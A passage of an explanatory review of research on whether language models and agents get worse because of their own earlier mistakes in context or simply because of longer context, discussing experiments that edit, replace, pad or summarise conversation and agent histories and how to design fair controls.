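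To find which part of the record caused the increase, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The failed call with this neutral message accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message added another 2.8 nats. In the program repair task, the error message slightly reduced the probability of repetition, but having the failed program in the context had a much larger effect.

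Length doesn't explain the effect of the call. When Gumaan lengthened the neutral message to match the error message, the effect of the call remained large, at 16.6 nats. The remaining effect of the message was 2.4 nats, although it is given as less than one nat in the paper's text.

A stronger control replaced the failed call in the context with a different failed call. In the two models tested this way, the replacement made the original failed call 13.7 nats less likely. Both were faulty versions of the same correct call and shared many tokens, so this difference probably understates how much the exact wording matters. The correct call also became 4.3 nats more likely after the failure, probably because it too resembled the failed call. Like the GPQA results, this points to copying rather than a general decline.

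### A repeated error isn't always a copy

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks, always choosing its most likely next token. With the usual record of failures left in the context, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action. When Gumaan deleted each failure from the context, the share rose to 80%. The first failure in a run can't be a repeat, and runs lasted at most six steps, so 80% is close to the maximum.

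The model couldn't have copied a call that was no longer in its context. It repeated the mistake because it was given the same context again and always chose the most likely continuation. Sampling tokens with some randomness would probably lower the repeat rate.

Keeping the failure in the context made exact repetition less common than leaving no record of it, the reverse of the result with planted calls. The difference is that the models were unlikely to produce the planted calls to begin with, while a call the agent had just made was, by definition, its most likely one. Measuring copying therefore requires knowing how often the model would produce the same error without the earlier one in its context. That rate may be near zero for a planted error but near 100% for the model's own error, in which case even a long series of identical failures is no evidence of copying.

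The study also has a single author, Gumaan, and covers only small models. The tendency to repeat failed calls weakened as models of the same family got larger. Extending this trend suggests that the tendency would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves the estimate anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate, and the study provides no evidence about the behavior of much larger agents.

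## Editing real conversations while keeping their length fixed

In the running-total task, each reply is a single number, so an experimenter can swap a wrong one for the right one without changing anything else. Replies in ordinary conversations are harder to edit because one reply may contain a draft, a question and a guess, and often has no single correct version. Researchers have therefore mostly replaced earlier replies in recorded conversations with neutral text, then checked whether the model's next reply improves.

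### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that a model normally receives in one message and revealed them one piece at a time. In one example, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A second language model plays the user, choosing and rewording each piece to suit the conversation so far.

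"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six kinds: programming, database queries, function calls, school mathematics, descriptions of tables, and summaries. Splitting each instruction across several messages lowered the average score by 39% of its original value. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

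Two of the results suggest that length isn't the main cause. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the drop already appeared when the instruction came in two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. Scores also differed by about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. If length were the main cause, scores should have dropped by about the same amount in runs that revealed the same pieces.

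But these results don't show the cause. In a split conversation, the facts are scattered over several messages, the context is longer, and it contains the model's own replies, many written before the model had the facts it needed. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models answer too early, rely too much on their earlier wrong answers, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write long replies full of assumptions, but they didn't test these causes separately.

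In one extra condition, the user restated every piece in a single message at the end of the split conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 59.1% without the restatement and 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. Scattered facts can't explain the remaining 14-point gap, because the last message contained every fact. The gap must come from the earlier conversation, which added both length and mistakes.

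Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* John has an 80-foot tree, can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, turns each log into 5 planks, and sells each plank for $1.20. The correct total is $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height, it treated the tree as a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume. It based every later turn on that volume and ended up with 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. When a placeholder replaced its earlier replies, the model got $96. This looks like a carried-over error, and it would have been one in a conversation of any length.

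### Replacing every earlier reply

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tests how much earlier replies matter across many such conversations. The researchers gave 627 split instructions of the same six kinds to GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. All five models scored lower than with the complete instruction, by 13.7 (Luna) to 22.4 (Qwen) points out of 100.

The researchers then replayed the recorded conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the same model write a new last reply. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose 2.7 points, from 0.550 to 0.577. The average loss from splitting was 18.6 points, so the edit recovered only about a seventh of it.

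The average conceals large differences.

| Conversations | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.7 | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| Function calls | +22.3 | 18.1 to 26.5 |
| Database queries | +3.6 | −0.7 to 8.0 |
| Programming | −13.3 | −18.0 to −8.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −14.9 | −18.6 to −11.1 |

The overall figure gives each combination of model and task equal weight, so we can recalculate it without a particular group. The average change would be about −1.2 points without the function calls and about +7.1 without DeepSeek. The claim that a model's earlier replies do harm on average therefore depends heavily on which tasks and models the researchers included.

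The loss in programming is easy to understand, since an earlier draft of a function can be useful even if it needs changes. DeepSeek's loss is harder to explain. Perhaps a model that sees "Acknowledged." in all its previous turns sometimes repeats it as its last reply. The researchers published their data, so anyone could count how often this happened.

The gain in function calls may have little to do with mistakes. These instructions come from a part of the benchmark where one request needs several calls. Suppose the user asks for the weather in Paris and, in a later message, for the weather in Rome. A model that has already written the Paris call may write only the Rome call at the end, and the scoring program would mark this wrong because it reads only the last reply. With "Acknowledged." in place of the Paris call, the model would be more likely to write both calls, so the score would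 improve because the experimenter had removed a correct reply. This explanation is a guess, but the experiment can't rule it out.

### Restoring the original length

Replacing a 200-word reply with a single word also shortens the context. To check whether the shorter context explains the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. They chose 10 conversations for each combination of model and task before seeing any results from this condition, and 264 of the 300 were usable.

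On these conversations, the short replacement raised the score by 6.9 points (95% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and the replacement of matching length raised it by 6.8 points (2.7 to 11.0). If repeating the word has no effect except to add length, then

short replacement − original = effect of removing the content + effect of shortening

matched replacement − original = effect of removing the content

and the difference between the two lines is the effect of shortening, 6.9 − 6.8 = 0.1 points. If shortening had produced the gain, restoring the length should have made most of it disappear.

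The estimate of the shortening effect is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 3.9 points. The upper end is larger than the 2.7-point gain across all the conversations. The evidence that the matched replacement still helped is stronger, because the whole interval for its effect lies above zero. Content therefore matters in these conversations, but length could still have a small effect.

A large length effect was also unlikely from the start. The researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens and replaced fewer than five replies per conversation on average across the 264 conversations, so the short replacement removed at most about 5,000 tokens from a typical conversation. When Llama-3.1-8B had to add up variables in Du and colleagues' whitespace experiments, it lost far less accuracy at about 5,000 tokens than at 30,000. The control shows that shortening wasn't the main cause in conversations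 of this size, but that finding may not hold after a hundred long replies.

### Words, tokens and odd text

The researchers acknowledge that equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, and the mismatch probably differs between tasks. In ordinary prose, many words are a single token, while "Acknowledged." probably takes two or more, so the filler may have more tokens than the reply it replaces. A function call written without spaces counts as one word but may contain a dozen tokens or more, so its filler may have far too few.

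This matters because function calls account for so much of the effect. With the length matched, function calls improved by 26 points (16 to 38) and database queries by 14 (2 to 28). These two tasks account for almost all of the average gain of 6.8 points, since (26 + 14) / 6 = 6.7. The length control may therefore be least exact where the gain is largest. Matching length by tokens for each model would settle the question with little extra effort.

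Hundreds of repetitions of one word are also unlike anything a model normally reads in a conversation. If such text confused the models, they should have done worse with the matched replacement than with the short one, and they didn't. More seriously, models may largely ignore it, like the repeated filler sentence in Gao and colleagues' tests. Repeating "Acknowledged." restores the number of words, but it may compete for attention much less than real text of the same length would.

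Keeping the user's messages fixed ensures that any change in the last reply comes from the edited history and not from the simulated user responding differently to it. But the simulated user wrote those messages in response to replies that are now missing. If the assistant had asked whether a range should include its endpoints, the user's "yes, include them" makes less sense once "Acknowledged." replaces the question. Such gaps would lower the edited conversation's score and make the earlier replies look more useful than they were. The replay also excludes anything a real user would have done differently, such as objecting to a wrong guess.

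### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing all the replies can't show which ones mattered, so the researchers also replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged." They kept the user's messages and had the model generate every later reply again. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse with the split instruction than with the complete one. For tasks marked right or wrong, this meant it had failed with the split instruction and succeeded with the complete one.

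In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score. In the average conversation, editing made no difference at 57.6% of the positions, helped at 31.5% and hurt at 10.8%. The distance between the edited reply and the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect (a correlation of −0.005), so the latest replies weren't consistently the most harmful.

The figure of 63.7% applies only to failures of this kind. Of the 2,989 conversations with scores for both versions, only 977 qualified, and the researchers took at most eight from each combination of model and task. A failed conversation has more room to improve than to get worse, and on tasks marked right or wrong, no edit can lower its score. The average gain of 14.8 points from a single edit is therefore weak evidence about conversations in general.

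Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. Among the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong tasks, 76 (48.4%) had at least one edit that turned failure into success. Suppose that every new attempt at a failed conversation has a 10.4% chance of success, no matter which reply the experimenter edits. The chance of at least one success in six attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.104)^6 = 0.48,

which is the observed share. Some variation of this kind is likely, even though the researchers used temperature 0, the setting at which a model is supposed to choose its most likely token every time. They repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, and 17 of them didn't give the same kind of result (better, unchanged or worse) in all three runs.

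Chance doesn't explain the whole result, because most of the selected edits kept their effect. But the study didn't restart each conversation from the same points with the original reply left in place, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to chance. That comparison would also help to interpret the experiment that replaced every reply, in which the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of the outcomes in both groups would probably have changed if the model had written its last reply again without the edit.

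### Conversations with human users

A language model played the user in all these conversations. Huang and colleagues also studied 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with 5 to 10 exchanges, from the WildChat and ShareLM collections. Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to the users' later messages, with either the full history or a reduced version of it. GPT-5 judged which of two replies was better.

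When the researchers replaced all earlier assistant replies with a placeholder, the new replies were modestly worse but stayed on topic about as well. When they used one-sentence summaries instead, the new replies were often as good as those based on the full history, or better. The summaries both shorten the context and remove details, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

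The earlier replies in this test came from the original chatbots, GPT-4 and other leading models of their time, not from the models under study. In a further test, Huang and colleagues put each model's own replies into the history, and the placeholder then often did about as well as the full history. Perhaps a model's own replies are more likely to mislead it, but the original replies may also have been better than those of the three smaller models.

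Huang and colleagues also ran 103 of the split mathematics problems and found that placeholders recovered part of the lost accuracy. But only their placeholder condition included an instruction explaining the placeholders and telling the model to focus only on the user's most recent message. This instruction could have helped by discouraging the model from returning to old answers, or hurt because these problems require facts from every message. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* added no such instruction and found that removing the replies changed the mathematics scores very little, but it tested mostly different models.

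Huang and colleagues controlled for length with natural text instead of a repeated word. They started with 96 turns in WildChat conversations that showed context pollution, their term for an error or a habit of style carrying over from an earlier reply into a later one. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote code for one plotting method and, when the user asked for another, kept a setting that the new method doesn't support. They replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia text or computer code of the same length and had the models answer again. The new replies showed no context pollution in any of the 96 cases.

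Wikipedia text is a better test of length than a repeated word because it competes for attention much as a real reply would. But the result was nearly certain in advance, since nothing in the earlier replies can carry over into the next one once they are gone. The test shows that length alone doesn't produce this particular kind of error, and hardly anyone would have expected it to. Checking whether the new replies were correct would be more informative, since a long Wikipedia article in the middle of a conversation could cause errors of its own. As with the one-at-a-time edits, the researchers also selected cases in which something had already gone wrong, and some of these would probably have come out better on a second attempt.

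### Replacing only the wrong replies

All of these experiments remove correct and incorrect replies together, so they can show that the history affects the next answer, but not that the mistakes in it do. Testing the effect of the mistakes would require replacing only the incorrect replies with filler of the same length, and comparing the result with a condition that replaces only the correct ones.

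The invented scores below show why both conditions are needed.

| Replies replaced with filler of equal length | If mistakes do the harm | If correct replies do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| Only the wrong ones | 63% | 55% |
| Only the others | 50% | 58% |
| All | 58% | 58% |

In both columns, replacing everything gains 3 points, close to the real average of 2.7. In the first column, the gain is 3 because the mistakes lower the score by 8 points and the other replies raise it by 5. In the second, the mistakes have no effect, and the whole gain comes from removing correct replies, as in the example of the Paris and Rome calls.

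The experimenter first has to decide which replies are wrong. A reply to an incomplete instruction can't contain the full answer, so a reasonable rule is to count it as wrong if it states or assumes something that contradicts the complete instruction or its solution. Whoever applies the rule should not know how the conversation ended, because knowing that it failed could tempt them to find mistakes.

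The edit must also cover every reply that uses a wrong value. In the conversation about John's tree, the invented diameter appears in the first reply after the user gives the height, and the next two replies contain a volume and a number of logs that depend on it. Replacing only the first reply would leave those wrong numbers in the context. Since long conversations tend to contain more wrong replies, the edits should replace about the same number of replies at similar positions in both conditions, at least in a subset of conversations.

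A better score after this edit would show that the mistakes did harm, but not that they had made the model more prone to new ones, because the score could improve simply because the model can no longer reuse the invented diameter. Detecting self-conditioning in the strict sense requires a last question that doesn't depend on the earlier replies. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the later user messages in their conversations as self-contained. On these, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 each did about as well with placeholders as with the full history. This suggests that old replies do little general damage to unrelated answers, but the evidence is weak because nobody sorted the histories by how many mistakes they contained.

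Recorded conversations could be used to test the effect of earlier mistakes directly. The experimenter would ask self-contained questions with known answers after histories that contain several wrong replies, then replace only those replies, ask the same questions again, and compare the error rates. The test would need many conversations. With 2,973 of them, the 95% interval around the average effect extended about 1.4 points on each side, while with 264 it extended more than 4 points, too wide to detect an effect of 2 or 3 points.

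## Judging remedies that change length and mistakes together

Suppose an engineer deletes the older half of a long conversation and the model's next answers improve. The deletion shortens the context and also removes some of the model's old mistakes, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two was making the answers worse. Most remedies have this problem. Summaries, shorter histories and fresh sessions remove text and mistakes together. Asking the model to reason or to check its work may weaken the influence of old mistakes, but it usually adds text. The cause matters because correcting the mistakes and keeping the rest of the conversation would help only if the mistakes were making the answers worse.

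### Trying a remedy on two histories

The experimenter can learn more by applying the remedy to two histories of equal length, one without mistakes and one with them. The table adds four invented remedies to the earlier running-total example, in which a fifth of the answers in the faulty history are wrong.

| Remedy | Turn 1 | Turn 100, correct history | Turn 100, faulty history |
|---|---|---|---|
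| None | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| A | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| B | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| C | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| D | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Remedy A raises the score by 6 points on both histories. This suggests that it reduces the effect of length, since the mistakes still lower the score by 10 points. Remedy B helps only when the history contains mistakes, so it probably reduces their effect. Remedy C raises the score by 6 points on the correct history and 14 on the faulty one, which suggests that 6 points come from reducing the effect of length and the other 8 from reducing the effect of mistakes.

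D also gains more on the faulty history (10 points, against 5 on the correct one), but it simply halves the error rate everywhere, including at turn 1, where the context is short and contains no mistakes. A general improvement in arithmetic could have the same effect. The experimenter should therefore also test the remedy at turn 1, and compare proportional reductions in error as well as percentage-point gains.

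Remedies that delete the history need more careful interpretation. If only the latest total remains, and it is correct, the two histories become the same text, so accuracy must be the same for both, say 95%. The gains are then 5 and 15 points, but the extra 10 points are the original gap between the histories. Only the 5-point gain is new information, and it combines the benefit of having less to read with the loss of correct examples.

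The remedy should also start just before turn 100. If it runs from the beginning, a remedy that only counteracts length will prevent some early mistakes, so the history will contain fewer of them and the remedy will seem to act on mistakes too. Small gains take many runs to detect. The 8-point difference between B's two gains has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 independent runs per cell, and about 2 points with 1,000.

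### Reasoning before each answer

The most successful remedy that Sinha and colleagues tried was to let Qwen3 models reason before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 was then about the same whether the history was entirely correct or entirely wrong. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of imitation of text. The experimenters removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the history contained only the final answers.

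Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have directed the models toward solving the task rather than producing the most likely continuation of the text. Alternatively, removing the old reasoning may have weakened the influence of earlier turns, so that the models processed each new turn independently.

Qwen3 could write out its work at turn 100 only when reasoning was on. Neither its training nor the absence of old reasoning from the history explains the whole difference between the two modes. The same model can run in either mode, so its training protects it only when it writes reasoning. The history contained bare answers in both modes.

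Qwen3 may have used its reasoning to add up all the values again from the user's messages, which would make its old totals irrelevant. Its reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, which fits this possibility. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, could add more than 100 values in a single turn, so at least some models can do this calculation. If Qwen3 did this, reasoning would protect it from its earlier mistakes only in tasks where the user's messages still contain everything it needs.

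An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing the same reasoning model on correct and faulty histories, each with the old reasoning kept or removed. If mistakes lower accuracy only when the old reasoning is present, removing it was protecting the model. If accuracy stays level in all four conditions, training is the better explanation. Keeping the reasoning makes the context much longer, so the correct and faulty histories that keep it must contain equal amounts of reasoning.

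A study of tool use, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), gives indirect evidence about the effect of removal. The researchers deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the model's actions and their results, in tasks that ran for two to eight turns. The success rate changed by at most 3.1 percentage points in three Qwen3 models, fell from 51.8% to 0.5% in Baichuan-M2-32B, and rose from 0.9% to 4.9% in R1-Distill-14B.

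Old reasoning therefore seems to have little net effect on Qwen3's success, which makes its removal a less likely explanation for the model's stability in the running-total task. But Li and colleagues didn't plant any mistakes, so they can't rule out that the benefit of losing old mistakes could have cancelled the harm of losing useful notes. Removing old reasoning can also add a lot of work even when success stays the same. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its old reasoning and 410 without it.

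*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3–5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark, but the upper end of Li and colleagues' interval for Qwen3-8B is a benefit of only 2.2 points. The two studies may have removed different parts of the history, since Li and colleagues always kept the reasoning from the current turn.

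### Why faulty reasoning is hard to construct

Gemma3 models also improved with chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt tells them to think step by step, but even then they did worse as the share of mistakes in the history rose.

This remedy lengthens the context, because the Gemma3 models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning was kept in the history. If each turn adds 100 tokens of reasoning, the history at turn 100 is about 10,000 tokens longer. In a harder version of the task, with ten words per turn, Gemma3-12B filled its context window and could no longer give valid answers.

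A fair test needs a faulty history in which the reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the total is 57 and the next word, "doubt", is worth −64, so the correct answer is −7. An experimenter who wants the wrong answer to be 3 has several options.

| Working in the history | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "doubt" is −64, and 57 − 64 = −7 | 3 | The answer contradicts the working |
| "doubt" is −54, and 57 − 54 = 3 | 3 | A wrong value for "doubt" stays in the context |
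| "doubt" is −64, and 57 − 64 = 3 | 3 | Every planted mistake is an addition error |

Sinha and colleagues point out that the model might learn from the contradiction in the first row to distrust its own reasoning. A small model may instead trust the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took 147 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-3B had solved correctly, kept the model's own steps and added a wrong final answer. The model then gave the wrong answer 69% of the time.

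The wrong value in the second row can cause a carried-over error if "doubt" comes up again. The experimenter draws words at random from a list of 100, so there is a 63% chance that the word at turn 100 has appeared before. If a fifth of the earlier turns contain a wrong lookup, about 18% of runs will have a wrong value for that word in the context. A model that reuses that value will seem to be self-conditioning.

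Even the error-free history can contain faulty reasoning. Two mistakes may cancel out, or the experimenter may correct a wrong answer and leave the bad working above it. The experimenter can avoid much of this by sampling many replies from the model at the same turn and building the histories from complete replies, both right and wrong. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, it takes about 20 samples to get each natural mistake. The experimenter would still need to match the lengths and exclude runs in which the last word already has a wrong value.

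### Asking the model to check its work

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total at every turn and to add up the whole history again if necessary. This improved accuracy in the early turns for Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing. But the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without them.

Recalculating from all the earlier values at every turn may correct mistakes at first, but it also makes the context grow much faster. If re-adding one old value takes about 10 tokens, a full recalculation at turn t takes about 10(t − 1). The working stays in the history, so these recalculations would add about 49,500 tokens by turn 100. A single accuracy curve shows only the net result of the corrections and the added length.

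Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly benefited from the check. Sinha and colleagues found that these models overthought the problem and often failed at the check, sometimes because of arithmetic errors. The check also had little to fix, since earlier mistakes hadn't lowered the models' accuracy at turn 100.

Extra checking can help even when the context contains no earlier mistakes by the model. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that long added text made models reason less and check themselves less often. When they took reasoning that models had written with the long text present and added a prompt to check everything again, the accuracy gap between the long and short contexts narrowed. The improvement in Gemma3's early turns is therefore weak evidence that the checks broke a cycle of self-conditioning, because they may only have made the model work more carefully.

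### Keeping only the recent turns

A sliding window keeps only the last few turns and deletes everything older. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3-12B and found that accuracy held up for longer with smaller windows. They conclude that limiting exposure to old mistakes reduces self-conditioning, but the window also limits context length. They describe this test, like the one with self-checks, only for runs in which the model's own mistakes accumulated, so it can't separate the effect of removing mistakes from the effect of shortening the context.

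A smaller window also reduces the number of visible mistakes but, on average, not their share. If one answer in ten is wrong, a window of five turns has a 59% chance of containing no mistakes, while a window of 20 has a 12% chance. On average, a tenth of the visible answers are wrong at either size. If the share of mistakes matters more than the number, more of a small window's benefit would come from shortening the text and less from hiding mistakes.

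The running total suits the window unusually well, because the next answer depends only on the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. But the window can't repair a wrong latest total, and the model can't recalculate it once the user's earlier messages are deleted. In a programming session, a deleted message may contain a requirement that still applies. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) shows that removing history has a drawback in shorter exchanges too. Models with the full history were better at preserving content that was already correct, while some with only the latest response were better at making improvements beyond what the feedback had asked for.

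A summary can keep the information that a window would delete, but it changes even more things at once. Şenol (2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*) gave three models tasks such as tracking a budget or an inventory over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, at matched difficulty. When a program replaced the history with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

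As Şenol acknowledges, the summary shortens the context, removes the model's replies and supplies the correct state, so we can't tell from the gain which of these changes caused it. Adding the same summary to the end of the full history would help separate these effects, because it supplies the correct state without shortening the context, much like the reminder of the count in Serval's ledger.

Another of Şenol's experiments found harm from earlier replies that weren't mistakes. The models received mathematics problems one piece at a time and had to give an answer or say that they needed more information. Mistral-7B solved 3 of 48 problems with its own replies in the context and 17 without them. With its replies present, it often kept asking for more information after receiving the last piece. Those requests had usually been correct in the earlier turns, so correcting the history wouldn't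 have removed them.

### Compressing an agent's history

Agents usually run under software that compresses their history when it gets too long. Comparing complete runs with and without compression can't isolate the effect of a single compression, because the runs soon diverge and may contain several compressions. To isolate that effect, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, restored the agent's environment to the moment of a compression. They then let the agent continue nine times from the original history and nine times from the summary, with no further compression.

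They did this for 197 compressions in AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated applications. In 151 cases, the agent needed more steps on average after the summary, but only 12 of these added more than five steps. In 11 cases, the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. Chance alone would produce at most about three such cases on average, so some of these drops were real.

In the runs that eventually failed, 43 of the 67 compressions left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and only 4 raised it. Many of the smaller changes are probably noise, since each success rate comes from nine continuations. If length or old mistakes had been the main problem when the history was compressed, shortening it should have helped more often, but the summaries may have cancelled the benefit by also omitting useful facts.

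*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison to test edits to records of failure specifically. An agent continued from the same restored state with a block of failed attempts left in its history, replaced by a summary, or deleted. The tasks involved planning, such as choosing courses or travel. The table gives the share of continuations that succeeded.

| Model | Kept | Summarised | Deleted |
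|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3% | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9% | 67.7% | 72.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

Deleting failures made every model less successful, though only slightly in two cases. This doesn't refute self-conditioning. The records included feedback from tools, so the agent could use them to see which options it had already ruled out, whereas a wrong running total gives no sign that it is wrong. Chen and colleagues also selected tasks that the agent had completed with its full history, which left little room for improvement.

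The value of the same record can change during a task. In one course-selection task, Qwen3-8B had made six failed checks. At step 15, it succeeded in all five runs when the record was kept and in none when it was summarized or deleted. At step 27, it recovered in two steps when the record was kept or summarized, but needed 12 when it was deleted. An experiment that edits the history at only one step could therefore support opposite advice depending on the step.

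Shortening the history doesn't always reduce the total number of prompt tokens a model processes. Always summarising the failures made Qwen3-4B process about 9,500 more prompt tokens per continuation, in cases where it succeeded both with and without the edit. Each continuation started from a shorter prompt, but the agent did more work afterwards.

### A paraphrase control that changed the answers

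*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026) tests whether a compressed history changes how a model reasons later. A second model rewrote the agent's past reasoning as short notes, leaving messages, actions and tool results intact. The agent then continued from each version. In 151 of 172 comparisons, it wrote less new reasoning after the short notes. Success hardly changed, rising from 165 to 166 of 174 continuations.

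The short notes differed from the originals in both wording and length, so Hristov added a control in which the rewritten reasoning had 90–110% as many words as the original. The median amount of new reasoning then changed by only 0.7%. Taken alone, this suggests that rewording isn't enough and that the agent writes less because its notes are shorter.

But in this control, the number of successful continuations fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. The paraphrases had evidently lost or distorted something the agent needed. An agent with worse notes may have to reason more, which could have hidden a tendency to write less after any rewrite. Hristov therefore concludes that the contribution of length remains unresolved.

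A better control would pad the short notes with neutral filler to the length of the original, so that only the length changed. Even then, the experiment would provide little evidence about self-conditioning, because Hristov didn't vary the number of mistakes in the history and the agents already succeeded in about 95% of cases.

### Whether current reasoning models still self-condition

Qwen3 is stable on the running total, but not on every task. Cheng and colleagues showed reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table gives their results, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

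| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only 2 to 3 points, but the test had just 60 problems, and neither model is still its developer's newest. Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, although it belongs to the family that stayed stable when every earlier total was wrong. The failed attempt contained a full solution to the same problem, while the running-total history contained only numbers. Perhaps wrong reasoning does more harm than wrong answers, which would support the idea that removing old reasoning protects a model. Or a wrong solution to the same problem may be easier to copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, was also among the models that did worse on repeated questions in *Pigeonholing*.

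The results from Cheng and colleagues don't isolate self-conditioning. The wrong attempts came from selected open models, so they were often not the tested model's own. The prompt without an attempt was also shorter, and a failed attempt at an unrelated problem would be a better control for length. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, and its accuracy gradually declined.

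A remedy's effect is easier to separate from the effect of length when the remedy changes the model instead of the context. *Pigeonholing* trained small models with reinforcement learning on conversations that contained planted mistakes. With mistakes in the context, these models did 43–60% better than models given the same kind of training without planted mistakes. Both versions read the same text, so its length can't explain the difference.

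Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh when it judged an earlier attempt wrong, and to reuse the answer when it judged the attempt correct. With a wrong attempt in the context, accuracy rose by 2 to 23 points on the four sets of problems, but stayed lower than with no attempt. With a correct attempt, the model did notably worse than before training. The training therefore helped only when the attempt was wrong, and part of that gain probably came from the model making less use of earlier attempts of either kind.

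## Testing agents whose mistakes have changed the world

Suppose an agent planning a trip books a flight for 12 May instead of 11 May. The wrong date is now in both the agent's context and the airline's database. If the agent then books the wrong hotel nights, the cause may be the longer context, or the mistake in its context may have made further mistakes more likely. The task may also have become harder, because the ticket no longer fits the rest of the trip.

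Editing the history to show a booking for 11 May doesn't affect the ticket, which is still for 12 May. The agent has no reason to change the ticket and may plan everything else around a flight it hasn't booked. It could therefore fail more often with the error-free history than with the original, even if reading its own mistakes makes it less accurate.

A damaged environment can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a result from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. Success per bug was 58.9% when the experimenters reset the code to a correct state between bugs, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the code they inherited.

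### Record, world and frozen state

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues separate what an agent reads from what its actions have changed. The *record* is everything the agent can read: the task, its own actions and reasoning, and the *receipts*, which are the environment's replies to those actions. The *world* is the set of database rows, files and stored values that the actions produced. A *frozen state* is a saved record and world that an experimenter can restart from any number of times.

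After a mistake, the experimenter can edit either half.

| | World still holds the error | World repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows the error | An ordinary run with a mistake | Someone repaired the error without telling the agent |
| Record shows the correct action | The usual error-free history | A run without the mistake |

Correcting the record is enough to reach the bottom right cell in the running-total task, but in an agent task the same edit leads to the bottom left cell, where the record doesn't match the world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination "off-support", meaning that the agent wouldn't normally encounter it. Testing this combination can still show how the agent responds to a different account of the same world. To measure the total effect of a mistake, they recommend restarting from a point before it, or changing the record and the world together.

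### Four versions of one history

The first experiment uses a benchmark from *AgentCE-Bench* (2026). An agent has to fill the empty slots of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools and entering one candidate in each slot. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues took 319 saved states from two thirds of the way through such tasks, each with a wrong choice already in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state for up to 24 steps. The score, called recovery, is the share of the next few unsolved slots (usually three) that hold the correct value at the end. A slot with a wrong choice counts as unsolved.

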